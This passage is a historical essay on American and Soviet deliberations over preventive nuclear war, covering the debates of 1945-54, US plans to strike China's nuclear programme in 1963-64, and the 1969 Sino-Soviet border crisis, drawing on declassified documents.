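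The journalist Clay Blair published the remark in "Passing of a Great Mind" in *Life* on 25 February 1957, seventeen days after von Neumann's death. Blair dated it to 1950 but did not say who had heard it. Blitz traced the usual citations from William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma* to a biography by Steve Heims, and from Heims to Blair. Several books therefore rely on a single source, which von Neumann never had a chance to correct.

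Blair knew von Neumann's reputation, and the opinion is plausible. Blair also reported him saying that with the Russians it was a question of when, not whether. In November 1951, von Neumann wrote to the former atomic energy commissioner Lewis Strauss that the Soviet-American conflict would probably end in total war, and that the United States should therefore arm as fast as possible. The letter is much better evidence of what he believed, but in it he recommended building weapons rather than attacking. He may well have said more in conversation. The exact words about one o'clock are an anecdote, and quoting them as a policy recommendation gives them too much weight.

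Von Neumann's remark also shows how little his argument depended on the Soviet programme, which would not have changed between one o'clock and five. If war is certain and the enemy is getting stronger, every hour of waiting is a loss, and there is no need to discuss sites, delay or retaliation. Someone who put the chance of war as high as a half would still have had to discuss all three. Von Neumann's certainty came from his judgment of Soviet intentions, not from game theory. He had strong feelings about those intentions but no special expertise in them.

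### A monopoly with very few bombs

The United States did not have the arsenal that Russell's short war would have required. The American figures below come from the government's declassified count, and the Soviet figures are later estimates by independent researchers.

| Year | US weapons | Soviet weapons (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
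| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

In the spring of 1947, none of the American bombs was assembled, and a trained team needed about two days to put one together. The number of bombs was among the country's closest secrets, so Russell and almost everyone else who wrote publicly about the American monopoly could not know its size. By the time the United States had hundreds of bombs, the Soviet Union had a few of its own, so there was hardly any period when America had enough weapons to do what the advocates wanted and the Soviet Union had none.

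Trojan, a war plan from the end of 1948, required 133 atomic bombs for an attack on seventy Soviet cities, more than twice as many bombs as the United States then had. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon assessed such an attack. According to Gentile, it concluded that the bombs would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without appreciably weakening the public's will, and might even "unify the people, and increase their will to fight". The committee still thought atomic bombing worthwhile in a war, because nothing else could do serious damage quickly. But leaders who accepted its findings would have had to expect a war to continue after a first strike.

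The other reason was the Red Army, which American planners thought could easily overrun much of Western Europe. Their 1946 plan, Pincher, was to withdraw from the continent, bomb the Soviet Union from bases in Britain, Egypt and India, and mobilise to invade it if the bombing failed. By 1948 they hoped to hold the Rhine after a fighting retreat. Under either plan, an American strike would have led to the invasion of America's allies. Russell had expected this too, and wrote to Marseille that Western Europe would be lost.

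The plans Broiler and Trojan, which Perkins cites, are weak evidence that the Pentagon itself advocated the harsher kinds of preventive war, because both were contingency plans. Gentile, who worked from the planning papers, finds that many planners believed in striking first. His best evidence is the Bikini report and what officers said and wrote in their own names. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, for instance, strongly advocated a preventive war in a classified memo to the Navy's General Board. But Gentile concludes that preventive war never became official policy.

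### NSC 68 and the affair of 1950

After the Soviet test, Truman's advisers had to decide whether to attack before the Soviet Union built more bombs. Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's planning staff, led the team that wrote the strategy paper NSC 68 between February and April 1950. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn. NSC 68 called for a huge military build-up and predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs and could do grave damage with a surprise attack.

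Even so, they rejected preventive war, partly on military grounds. They judged that an atomic attack would not by itself force the Kremlin to surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. The passage that Blitz quotes gives their other reasons. Launching a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, many of whom would doubt that the war was just or that their government had tried every reasonable route to a peaceful settlement. Such doubts would be more common in Western Europe, particularly if Soviet forces had occupied it and killed articulate opponents. The victors would then struggle to build a decent international order, and would be little closer to winning the conflict of ideas.

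This moral objection is partly about consequences. The authors worried about what Americans and Europeans would believe after a preventive strike, because the United States would need their support. That makes the objection harder to dismiss as squeamishness than a bare appeal to conscience. It also makes it open to evidence, since opinion might have been different after a Soviet provocation. The authors still wanted American forces to be alert enough to strike, if possible, before a Soviet blow landed, so they did not reject preemption.

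North Korea invaded the South in June, and talk of a wider war became common. On 25 August Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, an Omaha lawyer, told a crowd at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He said Americans would become "aggressors for peace". The speech was closer to a conditional threat than a plan of attack, though Matthews never explained what cooperation he meant. The State Department disowned it within a day. Truman reprimanded Matthews but kept him in office until the following summer, then made him ambassador to Ireland.

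General Anderson's case was more carefully worked out. In the official survey of the bombing of Japan, which he helped to write, he argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". By that definition, any hostile arms programme is already an attack, and destroying it is self-defence. He also argued, in lectures at the Air War College, that most bombers would get through any defence, so the only protection was to destroy the enemy's air power at its source.

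Major General Orvil Anderson told a reporter that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if someone gave him the order. He gave no source for the number. American intelligence had little recent photography of the Soviet interior and had recently misjudged the date of the first Soviet test by years. The Air Force suspended Anderson on 1 September 1950, and the interview ended his career. That evening Truman said in a broadcast that Americans did not believe in aggressive or preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators.

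Bernard Brodie, one of the first strategists to write about nuclear weapons, wrote to Anderson that being removed had brought Anderson's opinion to the country's attention more forcefully than anything else could have. Brodie later said that, at least before 1950, the believers in preventive war were "a very small but earnest minority".

Truman's best-known statement on preventive war is that war prevents nothing except peace. A chapter of *Ethical Realism*, reprinted in *Book Excerpt* (2006) by VPM, a Virginia public broadcaster, opens with that line and argues that history has demolished the case for preventive war, because the Soviet Union turned out weaker than it seemed and collapsed on its own. Truman could not have known that would happen. The line comes from his memoirs, and Gentile warns that he was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s. The 1950 broadcast partly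 answers that objection, since it shows that Truman rejected preventive war in public at the time. In private he was less consistent. In January 1952, frustrated by the truce talks in Korea, he wrote in a journal that the right course would be a ten-day ultimatum to Moscow, backed by the threat of all-out war and the destruction of Soviet and Chinese cities, though he never sent one.

### Eisenhower decides

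The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. On 8 September President Eisenhower sent his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, a note about what would happen if Moscow kept arming and refused all arms control. The United States would have to stay ready indefinitely to inflict greater losses than the Soviets could inflict in return. If the cost would drive the country into war or dictatorship, Eisenhower wrote, Americans would have to consider whether duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

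The president was describing the commitment problem, but he also feared the effects of a long peace on American government, as much as he feared Soviet strength. He was raising a question, not proposing an attack, but no other document shows a president of those years putting such a question so seriously to his secretary of state.

Several groups of officers advised President Eisenhower in favor of preventive war. In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately starting a war before the Soviet Union could fatally harm the United States with hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the principles on which the country was founded.

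Project Control, a study that Colonel Raymond Sleeper ran at the Air University in Alabama in 1953 and 1954, produced a more elaborate scheme. Sleeper drew on how Britain had policed its colonies from the air between the world wars, and his teams of officers and hired scholars tested the idea on the histories of Germany and Japan. They then designed a campaign against the Soviet Union in three stages. During "persuasion", American aircraft would patrol the edges of Soviet territory and fly reconnaissance missions deep into it, while the United States pressed for the end of the Iron Curtain and the unification of Germany. If that failed, the United States would apply "pressure" with atomic attacks that increased gradually, mainly on military targets, while leaving room for early negotiations. The last stage was "administration". The planners thought that the United States would stay far enough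 ahead of the Soviet Union to carry out the campaign until at least 1957.

Sleeper was formally a conditional threat, but one of its aims was a new government in Russia. Lackey's complaint about Russell, that nobody could accept such an ultimatum, applies much better to Sleeper, because the men who had to accept its terms would lose power by doing so. The study also depended on the Soviets not using their own bombs on Europe or the United States during the early attacks.

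In the summer of 1954 Sleeper briefed the secretary of defence, the director of the CIA and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Radford believed that the United States had the forces to carry out Sleeper's plan and wanted it to go to the White House, but he thought it practical only if all the allies agreed. That condition was nearly impossible to meet, because the allies, unlike the United States, were within reach of the Red Army. The Air Force then sent Sleeper back to a bomber wing, and interest in his plan faded without him.

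By 1954, a shortage of bombs was no longer the obstacle to a preventive strike. According to a US Navy officer's record, *Briefing given to the representatives of all services at SAC Headquarters* (1954), the Strategic Air Command (SAC) told about thirty officers on 15 March that it planned to send more than 700 bombers over the Soviet Union and leave it a smoking, radiating ruin within two hours. When asked how this fitted the policy of never striking first, SAC's commander, General Curtis LeMay, replied that he was not advocating preventive war, but that he thought the country would strike first if an enemy pushed it far enough into a corner.

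Eisenhower objected to what would follow such a success. In June he asked a gathering of senior officers at Quantico to imagine that they had won. Everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok, he said, would be in ruins and starving, with no government, and he asked what the civilised world was supposed to do about it. NSC 68 had made a similar point four years earlier, when the United States had a sixth as many bombs. The larger arsenal had since removed the doubts about whether the bombing would work, but it had also made the problem of what to do afterwards worse.

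On 11 August 1954 Eisenhower told reporters that preventive war was impossible in modern conditions and that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed one. In December his National Security Council wrote in its basic policy statement that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war and any act intended to provoke war. Eisenhower still kept the option of preemption. He told the council that year that the United States could win a world war only by paralysing the enemy at the outset, and he left LeMay's bombers ready to attempt this.

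## The United States and the Chinese bomb, 1963 to 1964

Less than a decade after Eisenhower rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union, President John F. Kennedy considered a much smaller attack, on the few sites where China was trying to build a bomb. On 10 January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". Bundy said the United States should be prepared to act unless China agreed to stop. Twelve days later Kennedy told his National Security Council that the Chinese would be "our major antagonists of the late 60's and beyond".

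Burr and Richelson, who reconstructed the episode from declassified papers, found that nobody in Kennedy's government had yet worked out what a Chinese bomb would change or what an attack would achieve. William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled Kennedy thinking aloud about "kind of an anonymous airplane" that could take out the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple". In 1988 Bundy dismissed such discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The papers show that he was wrong about the planning, but intent is harder to judge because no document shows Kennedy ordering an attack.

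### Looking for a Soviet partner

The diplomat W. Averell Harriman wrote to Kennedy in January 1963 that the United States could compel China to stop its nuclear program if the Soviet Union joined in "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". In February Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official who had led the drafting of NSC 68, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how "persuasion, pressure, or coercion" might get China to sign a nuclear test ban.

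The chiefs replied on 29 April with a long list of options, from propaganda, sabotage and blockade to a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air raids on the nuclear plants, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a single Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, as acting chairman, wrote in the cover memorandum that it was "unrealistic to use overt military force". He warned that China might sign under attack and then break its word, and that the United States, if it acted alone, would risk retaliation and a wider war and struggle to justify itself abroad. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between "escalation and quick acquiescence", but they doubted that Moscow would be interested.

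LeMay's memorandum is weaker evidence against a raid than the quotation suggests, even if it looks restrained for a man whose bombers had been ready to destroy the Soviet Union in two hours. Nitze had asked about getting a treaty signed. Bombing is a poor way to make a government keep a treaty, but wrecking a reactor doesn't require the owner's cooperation. The chiefs' worries about retaliation and world opinion did apply to a raid as well.

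Bundy raised China with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch on 17 May. Dobrynin would not discuss it, and complained instead about the multilateral force, an American plan for a NATO missile fleet in which West Germany would have a share. In June a Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, wrote a paper called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("Chicom" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). He proposed a series of joint US-Soviet steps, beginning with Soviet persuasion and ending with air strikes. He thought the Soviets would refuse unless Washington dropped or changed its plan for the missile fleet. Kennedy wondered about giving up the plan, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

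On 21 June Foster told Kennedy that if the two powers could get together, they could handle the Chinese, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote the remark in his diary. The official published record of the meeting omits those words, but the National Security Archive printed them after the Department of Energy released the passage.

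Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev was willing to take action against the Chinese programme himself "or to accept U.S. action". Khrushchev would not say. He denied that a nuclear-armed China would threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that having the bomb would make it "more restrained", since those without such weapons shouted the loudest. A Chinese delegation had just broken off a bitter round of talks in Moscow, and a leak about joint action against a fellow communist state would have hurt him badly. The Soviets raised the subject in Washington themselves six years later, after fighting on the Chinese border.

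### Bombers, commandos and a columnist

The United States kept planning without the Soviets. On 31 July William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior Pentagon official, secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan for a conventional attack that would cause the "severest impact and delay" to China's programme. The next day Kennedy spoke of a "menacing situation" at a press conference. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) reports that the chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, was dissatisfied with an air plan in November. By mid-December the chiefs had a plan, but it required many sorties, which is probably why they suggested looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites.

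The Chinese Nationalists, who had ruled Taiwan since losing the civil war, proposed a commando raid as another option. Their leader's son, General Chiang Ching-kuo, visited Washington in September 1963 and asked for American transport and technical help. McGeorge Bundy said the United States was "very interested" in whether they could plan something to delay the bomb, but he wanted careful study first. Kennedy asked Chiang whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without losing their planes on the way. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called it feasible the day before. Kennedy, who had approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba on similar assurances, said he wanted no more operations based on hope.

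McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint planning group, whose papers are still unavailable. The Americans wanted to know whether the supposed reactor at Baotou was running, because a running reactor would have been off limits to attack. That autumn they tried to have a Nationalist pilot fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou, but the flight failed.

In September and October the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy and his inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China from becoming a nuclear power "by whatever means". He called the "nuclear sterilization" of China a "technically easy problem" that would take a "few rather small bangs". Alsop had good access to the White House, and he was right that Kennedy and his advisers were interested in the idea. But no known document records such an agreement, and the officials who had to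 plan an attack did not find it easy. In December William Bundy was unsure whether anything was "really feasible".

### What a Chinese bomb would change

While the planners looked for a way to attack, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, asked how much the bomb mattered. He worked with officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, and finished a draft of more than 200 pages in June 1963. The version that circulated widely, *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963), is dated 15 October and about half as long.

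Johnson argued that American nuclear forces could reach China, while China would be unable to reach the United States for many years. With a regional arsenal, China could do "significant but hardly crippling damage" to American forces and bases in Asia, but the United States could destroy China as a functioning state. He therefore thought China was most unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless its mainland came under serious attack, and that deterring such an attack was the only direct military use its bombs would have. Because early Chinese bombers and missiles would be easy targets, Chinese leaders would also have to worry that aggression might provoke an American strike on these forces, which could make them more careful in a crisis.

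Some officials thought the United States had kept wars in Asia limited because it alone could escalate to nuclear weapons, and that a Chinese bomb would end this advantage by making, say, a large amphibious landing too dangerous. Johnson replied that China could not bomb a landing force without expecting a nuclear attack on itself. He also thought the American advantage was smaller than it looked, because using nuclear weapons in Asia would do so much political damage that the threat was hard to believe, and it was no use against guerrillas. The real loss, in his view, would be the freedom, in some circumstances, to attack China with nuclear weapons at little risk of a nuclear reply.

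Johnson also used a study by the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's think tank. The study found that even if China had a hundred weapons and struck first, American nuclear forces in the Pacific, with some reinforcement, could destroy enough of the remaining Chinese weapons to end the serious threat to the American position there.

The political dangers worried him more. China might frighten its neighbours into accommodating it, probe American commitments in places such as the small Nationalist-held islands off its coast, and push India towards building its own bomb. He recommended reassuring Asian governments, keeping enough conventional forces nearby and playing down the nuclear test when it came. He advised against starting "pre-emptive counterforce operations" against China's nuclear forces unless specific Chinese aggression clearly justified them.

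Analysts disagreed about how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be. Denney's *Probable Consequences of a Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation* (1963), a paper from the State Department's intelligence bureau, stressed that China knew it was weak, and Johnson drew on it in his work. RAND's analysts also expected China to be cautious. But the Institute for Defense Analyses, which worked for the Pentagon, thought a Chinese bomb would raise the risk of nuclear war. In October 1964 the Pentagon's international security office warned that by 1980 Americans would have to think of 100 million dead whenever a serious conflict with China threatened.

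George Rathjens, an arms control official, put the objection best in December 1964, when he argued that losing two or three of its biggest cities would devastate the United States far more than a similar loss would devastate China. Johnson had compared the damage each side could do to the other. In Rathjens's view, a much weaker Chinese force might still deter a president. Johnson had partly conceded this, writing that China might count on American unwillingness to risk even a few cities over a marginal issue. But he thought the threat would not be very plausible, because China would be inviting its own destruction.

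Rusk and his senior officials discussed the paper in mid-October and liked it, according to the State Department's *Highlights From Secretary of State Rusk's Policy Planning Meeting*. Some were less relaxed than Johnson. One concern was that a threat to drop a single bomb on Calcutta might give China considerable leverage. They also agreed to reword a sentence about Chinese fears of an American "pre-emptive" strike, because it could suggest that Washington was considering one, which the paper had ruled out.

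A few weeks later Robert Komer wrote to his boss, McGeorge Bundy, that if China was going to be "basically cautious", there was "less incentive for us" to attack. This is the clearest surviving sign that Johnson's analysis made the case for a strike seem weaker to an official. But Komer was already inclined to be sceptical, and he wrote just after an interagency group had discussed "how to strangle the baby in the cradle".

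### Whether an attack would work

Johnson's boss, Walt Rostow, had promised Rusk a separate study of direct action. Johnson wrote that study too, and officials from the State Department, Pentagon, CIA and arms control agency discussed a draft in February 1964, three months after Kennedy's assassination. The study was still secret when Burr and Richelson wrote their article, but it is now public. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), dated 14 April, Johnson started from his earlier conclusion that the bomb was not important enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks", then examined what an attack could do.

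The United States knew of two production sites, a supposed plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. It could disable both without nuclear weapons, but destroying them so completely that China had to start over would take a fairly heavy air attack. Two other areas might contain plutonium facilities. Within a year the United States would have photographed the whole country, but some of the photographs would be old, and a reactor was small enough to miss. Johnson asked how people would react to the "half-finished U.S. effort" if the bombers left a plant standing and China went on making weapons.

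Johnson estimated that an attack would gain a few years at best, "perhaps four to five", but did not explain how he reached this figure. After that the United States would have to decide whether to bomb the rebuilt plants "under less favorable circumstances". To do lasting damage it would have to destroy laboratories, which aerial photographs could not identify, and probably kill China's nuclear scientists and engineers. He could suggest only two uses for the time gained, strengthening China's neighbours or putting China on the defensive over disarmament, and neither would stop China from trying again.

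Johnson did not expect China to answer a conventional raid with nuclear weapons, even if it had a few. He thought a conventional attack on Taiwan was more plausible. Washington would then have to hit back and suffer further political harm, or do nothing and damage its relations with the Nationalists. The Soviets would probably not fight over Chinese reactors, but the United States would need clear signs of that in advance, and he thought Moscow was very unlikely to give any.

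Most of the study is about justification. Johnson ruled out a simple "power play", alone or with the Soviets, as too damaging. He thought a raid would be easiest to defend as a response to a major Chinese attack across a border, for example in Korea or India, but this was the least likely kind of Chinese military action. China's support for the war in South Vietnam would not be enough to justify one. A warning that aggression would bring an attack on the nuclear plants might deter China, but it would also prompt China to put air defences around them.

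Johnson considered using arms control instead. The United States could seek treaties denying any new country the right to nuclear weapons, then enforce them against China. France would probably refuse to join, and the Soviets could stay out or make clear they would not accept military action. Even treaties with economic sanctions would not authorise bombing. China would probably have tested a bomb before the negotiations ended.

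American officials were also telling Asians that a Chinese bomb would not matter much, so they could hardly justify an attack by saying that it mattered a great deal. China would present the attack as a white nation's effort to keep non-white countries in "permanent military inferiority". Johnson's reasoning here was more practical than moral. He counted other people's belief that an attack was wrong as one of its disadvantages, as NSC 68 had done.

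He agreed with the advocates that there was a limited window for an attack. After a test, other governments would increasingly accept China as a nuclear power, and once it had a stockpile, only an attack on its airfields and missile sites would offer much assurance of preventing nuclear retaliation. An early attack was militarily better than a late one, but he thought the window would probably close before China did anything that would make an attack acceptable.

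That left covert action, which he called the most politically feasible option. The CIA had no agents on the ground who could do it. The Nationalists had no bombers of their own, so an air raid in their name would reveal American involvement. They could drop a team of about a hundred men, who might overwhelm the guards for a while and damage key equipment before the Chinese killed them. Nationalist teams routinely went on missions with almost no chance of survival. They would have to hit all the plants at once to stop production altogether, because one raid would put every other site on alert. China might also make superficial repairs, leaving American photo analysts unsure whether the raid had worked.

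Johnson preferred to keep this option for a case of Chinese aggression, but he did not reject it. In a later summary he also acknowledged that a successful attack could have benefits, above all removing India's immediate reason to build a bomb. Rathjens thought Johnson had given this too little weight. That criticism has some merit, since India's reaction was one of Johnson's main worries, and a five-year delay might have mattered more to India than to China.

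### The plutonium error

The CIA assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first test devices had. A simple bomb takes less plutonium than uranium, and enriching uranium to weapons grade is laborious. When a U-2 photographed a closely guarded complex at Baotou in March 1963, analysts took it for a plutonium plant, apparently because it resembled a French one. The complex actually made uranium tetrafluoride, a material used in making enriched uranium.

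American officials made the opposite mistake about Lanzhou. They judged that the building had room for about 1,800 compressor stages, while weapons-grade uranium required 4,000. Johnson's first study put the plant's completion in 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968 or later. But the plant produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964. Taiwan's intelligence service had believed in 1963 that Lanzhou was already active, but apparently nobody in Washington took that view seriously.

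In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower and instruments at Lop Nur, in China's western desert. In an estimate dated 26 August, the CIA judged that this was a nuclear test site that could be ready in two months. It thought China would probably not test before 1965, however, because it believed the plant at Baotou could not have made enough plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that anyone would build the tower so long before a test. He had also read an agent's report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October. Two outside nuclear experts, Albert and Richard Latter, complained directly to the CIA about the assumption that the bomb would use plutonium.

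The mistake would have affected a strike as well as the forecast. Commandos sent to destroy a reactor at Baotou would have found none there. Bombers sent to both known sites would have hit Lanzhou, which was making bomb material, though the planners thought it was unfinished. But workers at Jiuquan, a complex missing from Johnson's list of known production sites, made the first nuclear components in April 1964 and assembled the test device, with its uranium core, on 19 August. After that, destroying both Baotou and Lanzhou would not have prevented the first test. Johnson had been right to doubt the target list, although he feared a second plutonium reactor.

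### The decision of September 1964

Rostow sent the attack study to McGeorge Bundy on 22 April 1964 and described it as the broad consensus of the group that had discussed it. Two days earlier, Bundy and his aide Michael Forrestal had complained that Rostow's summary of Johnson's first study "defused the issue too much", because they thought a Chinese bomb would have "far greater political consequences" than Rostow believed. Doubts about sorties and hidden sites would not have settled this disagreement, which was about how much harm the bomb would do.

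Rusk was more receptive. On 1 May he put a short version of Johnson's findings into President Lyndon Johnson's evening reading. It advised against attacking the Chinese plants except possibly as part of a response to major Chinese aggression. There is no sign that the president read the attack study itself, and the copy in his library has no markings showing that Bundy did.

By September the test looked close. William Bundy, now at the State Department, suggested that Rusk use a speech to hint at preventive action. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China prepare for an attack and give it a justification for its bomb.

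Over lunch on 15 September, Rusk told McGeorge Bundy, McCone and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara that he did not need to know exactly when China would test, because he knew a test was inevitable, according to McCone. The four decided that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". If war broke out with China for other reasons, they would consider attacking the plants. They also wanted to ask the Soviets about a joint warning, or even "a possible agreement to cooperate in preventive military action". The president approved all of this the same day. When Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations, brought up the Chinese plants, White House staff told him "to keep his mouth shut".

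Bundy met Dobrynin again on 25 September. The ambassador blamed the quarrel with China on Mao's "personal megalomania", but he assumed China would get the bomb and said it had "no importance" against either the Soviet Union or the United States. Four days later the State Department announced that China might test soon, to reduce the shock. On 15 October CIA scientists finally dropped their argument about plutonium supplies and wrote that China could test at any time, and probably would within six to eight months.

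China exploded its bomb the next day. President Johnson said that it came as "no surprise" in the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964), but his experts were surprised that the bomb used uranium. Seaborg told the cabinet on 20 October that the fallout came from a uranium bomb, according to an entry reproduced in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001).

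### Why there was no strike

Soviet refusal is the most directly supported explanation for why the United States did not attack, and Burr and Richelson think it effectively settled the argument. It clearly ended the idea of a joint attack. But the president had rejected a unilateral attack ten days before Dobrynin refused, so Dobrynin's refusal cannot explain that decision. Khrushchev's refusal in 1963 may have contributed to it, since the president and his advisers had little reason to expect a better answer in 1964.

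The election was seven weeks away, and Lyndon Johnson was running as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater. An attack on China would have badly damaged his campaign. But if votes had been his main reason for holding back, he should have been more interested in a strike after he won in November, when China had barely begun to build an arsenal. Officials kept raising the idea. Chiang Kai-shek asked for the means to destroy China's nuclear plants, and a strike was among the options before a presidential panel on nuclear proliferation. The panel did not recommend an attack, and Johnson did not order one.

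Vietnam better explains what Johnson did both before and after the election. He wanted to fight there without bringing China into the war, and bombing its nuclear plants could have brought it in. McNamara thought the same war could justify a strike. In early November he told the Joint Chiefs that the Chinese bomb was the greater long-term threat, and that heavy bombing of North Vietnam would make the plants worth attacking too. Johnson ruled out a strike because he feared a war with China.

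Robert Johnson's analysis probably had the most influence on what kind of attack the advisers would still consider. The September decision closely follows his advice to act only in the course of wider hostilities, which Rusk had passed to the president in May. But if the four advisers had fully accepted his argument that the bomb would change little, they would have had no reason to propose a joint attack with the Soviets. They seem to have accepted his warnings about acting alone more readily than his low estimate of the threat. Burr and Richelson point out that his forecast of a cautious nuclear China later proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears, though the advisers could not have known this at the time.

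Kennedy, the president most drawn to an attack, probably never saw the first study, and he died before Robert Johnson finished the second. Nobody can know whether the studies' argument would have changed his mind.

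## The Soviet Union and China, 1969

The Soviet Union declined in 1963 and 1964 to help the United States stop China's nuclear programme. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked what the Americans would do if Moscow destroyed the programme by itself. China had been a nuclear power for almost five years, but the CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of strategic bombers. A successful strike would have destroyed this force before it grew large enough to survive an attack and retaliate. Such a strike would have been preventive, since there is no sign that anyone in Moscow expected a Chinese nuclear attack, although American officials usually called it "preemptive".

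### The fighting on the border

The two communist states had been quarrelling for a decade over ideology, nuclear help that Moscow withdrew in 1959, and a border that China said the tsars had forced on it. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) uses Chinese and Russian sources to reconstruct how the quarrel became a war scare. On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers dug in on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that Russians call Damansky. The next morning they ambushed a Soviet patrol, and 31 Soviet border guards died in the fighting.

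Mao Zedong had approved the attack. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries, and Mao apparently wanted to show that China would fight. Soviet leaders concluded instead that China had become reckless. On 15 March the two sides fought over the island again, and most scholars think the Soviet side started it. The Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds at some 2,000 Chinese. Nobody knows how many died. The scholar Thomas Robinson put Chinese casualties at 800 in one work and 39 in a later one.

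The worst clash after March came on 13 August near Tielieketi in Xinjiang, in the far west of China. Soviet troops with tanks and two helicopters ambushed a Chinese unit and killed 38 soldiers.

In 1965 the Soviet Union had 14 divisions near the border, only two of them ready for combat. By 1969 it had between 27 and 34, about half of them ready, with up to 290,000 men. In December the CIA (1969) counted about 30, plus six Mongolian divisions and some 70,000 border troops. China had about 59 divisions in the area, but they were lightly armed and had few vehicles. Since 1967 the Soviets had kept mobile nuclear missiles with a 500-mile range near the border. China had surface-to-air missiles at only 39 sites, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000). Soviet bombers could probably have reached China's nuclear plants, but Soviet commanders also had to consider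 the war that might follow.

### Grechko, Ogarkov and a defector's memoir

The best-known account of the argument in Moscow comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who began passing information to the CIA in the 1970s and defected in 1978. In his memoir, *Breaking with Moscow* (1985), he wrote that after the March ambush Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use multi-megaton bombs without restriction to "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior general, objected that this would inevitably mean world war. He also opposed a smaller attack on the nuclear sites, arguing that a few bombs would "hardly annihilate" a country of China's size and that the Chinese would then fight without end.

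Grechko's proposal, as Shevchenko tells it, went far beyond delaying a weapons programme and was closer to the war that some American officers had wanted against the Soviet Union around 1950. Ogarkov's objection to the smaller attack was more serious than it would have been for the United States in 1964, when American planners expected that China would at worst respond to a raid by attacking Taiwan. The Soviet Union shared a border thousands of miles long with China, and a Chinese army could threaten Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and the only railway connecting them to the rest of the country. Shevchenko wrote that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, was "terrified" of an invasion by millions of Chinese.

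Shevchenko's testimony has weaknesses. In September 1969 he was a diplomat at the United Nations, so he did not attend the Politburo's meetings. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) summarizes 28 American documents from 1969 and early 1970, one of which records a conversation with him. He told the American diplomat Michael Newlin that the Chinese were wrong to think the Kremlin would not "use larger-than-tactical nuclear weapons". As Burr points out, Shevchenko sounds much less hawkish in his memoir. He may have played down his earlier views when he wrote it. Or he may have been delivering a threat on instructions, in which case he had helped to spread the impression that Moscow was close to war, and may have remembered it as closer than it was.

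Gerson takes the exchange between Grechko and Ogarkov from Shevchenko, though he cites other work for more evidence of Grechko's views. He found the central archives in both countries hard to use, and saw no evidence that Moscow had ever seriously considered a nuclear strike.

In *Letter, A. Grechko to the CPSU CC* (Grechko, 1969), dated 31 December and now available in translation, Grechko urged the party's Central Committee to concede no Soviet territory in the border talks that had begun by then. He wanted to give the Chinese no reason to think the Soviet position "unsteady". This fits his reputation as a hard-liner, but the letter is about islands and mountains and contains nothing about a strike. No Politburo record of the argument that Shevchenko describes is publicly known.

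### Warnings in Washington

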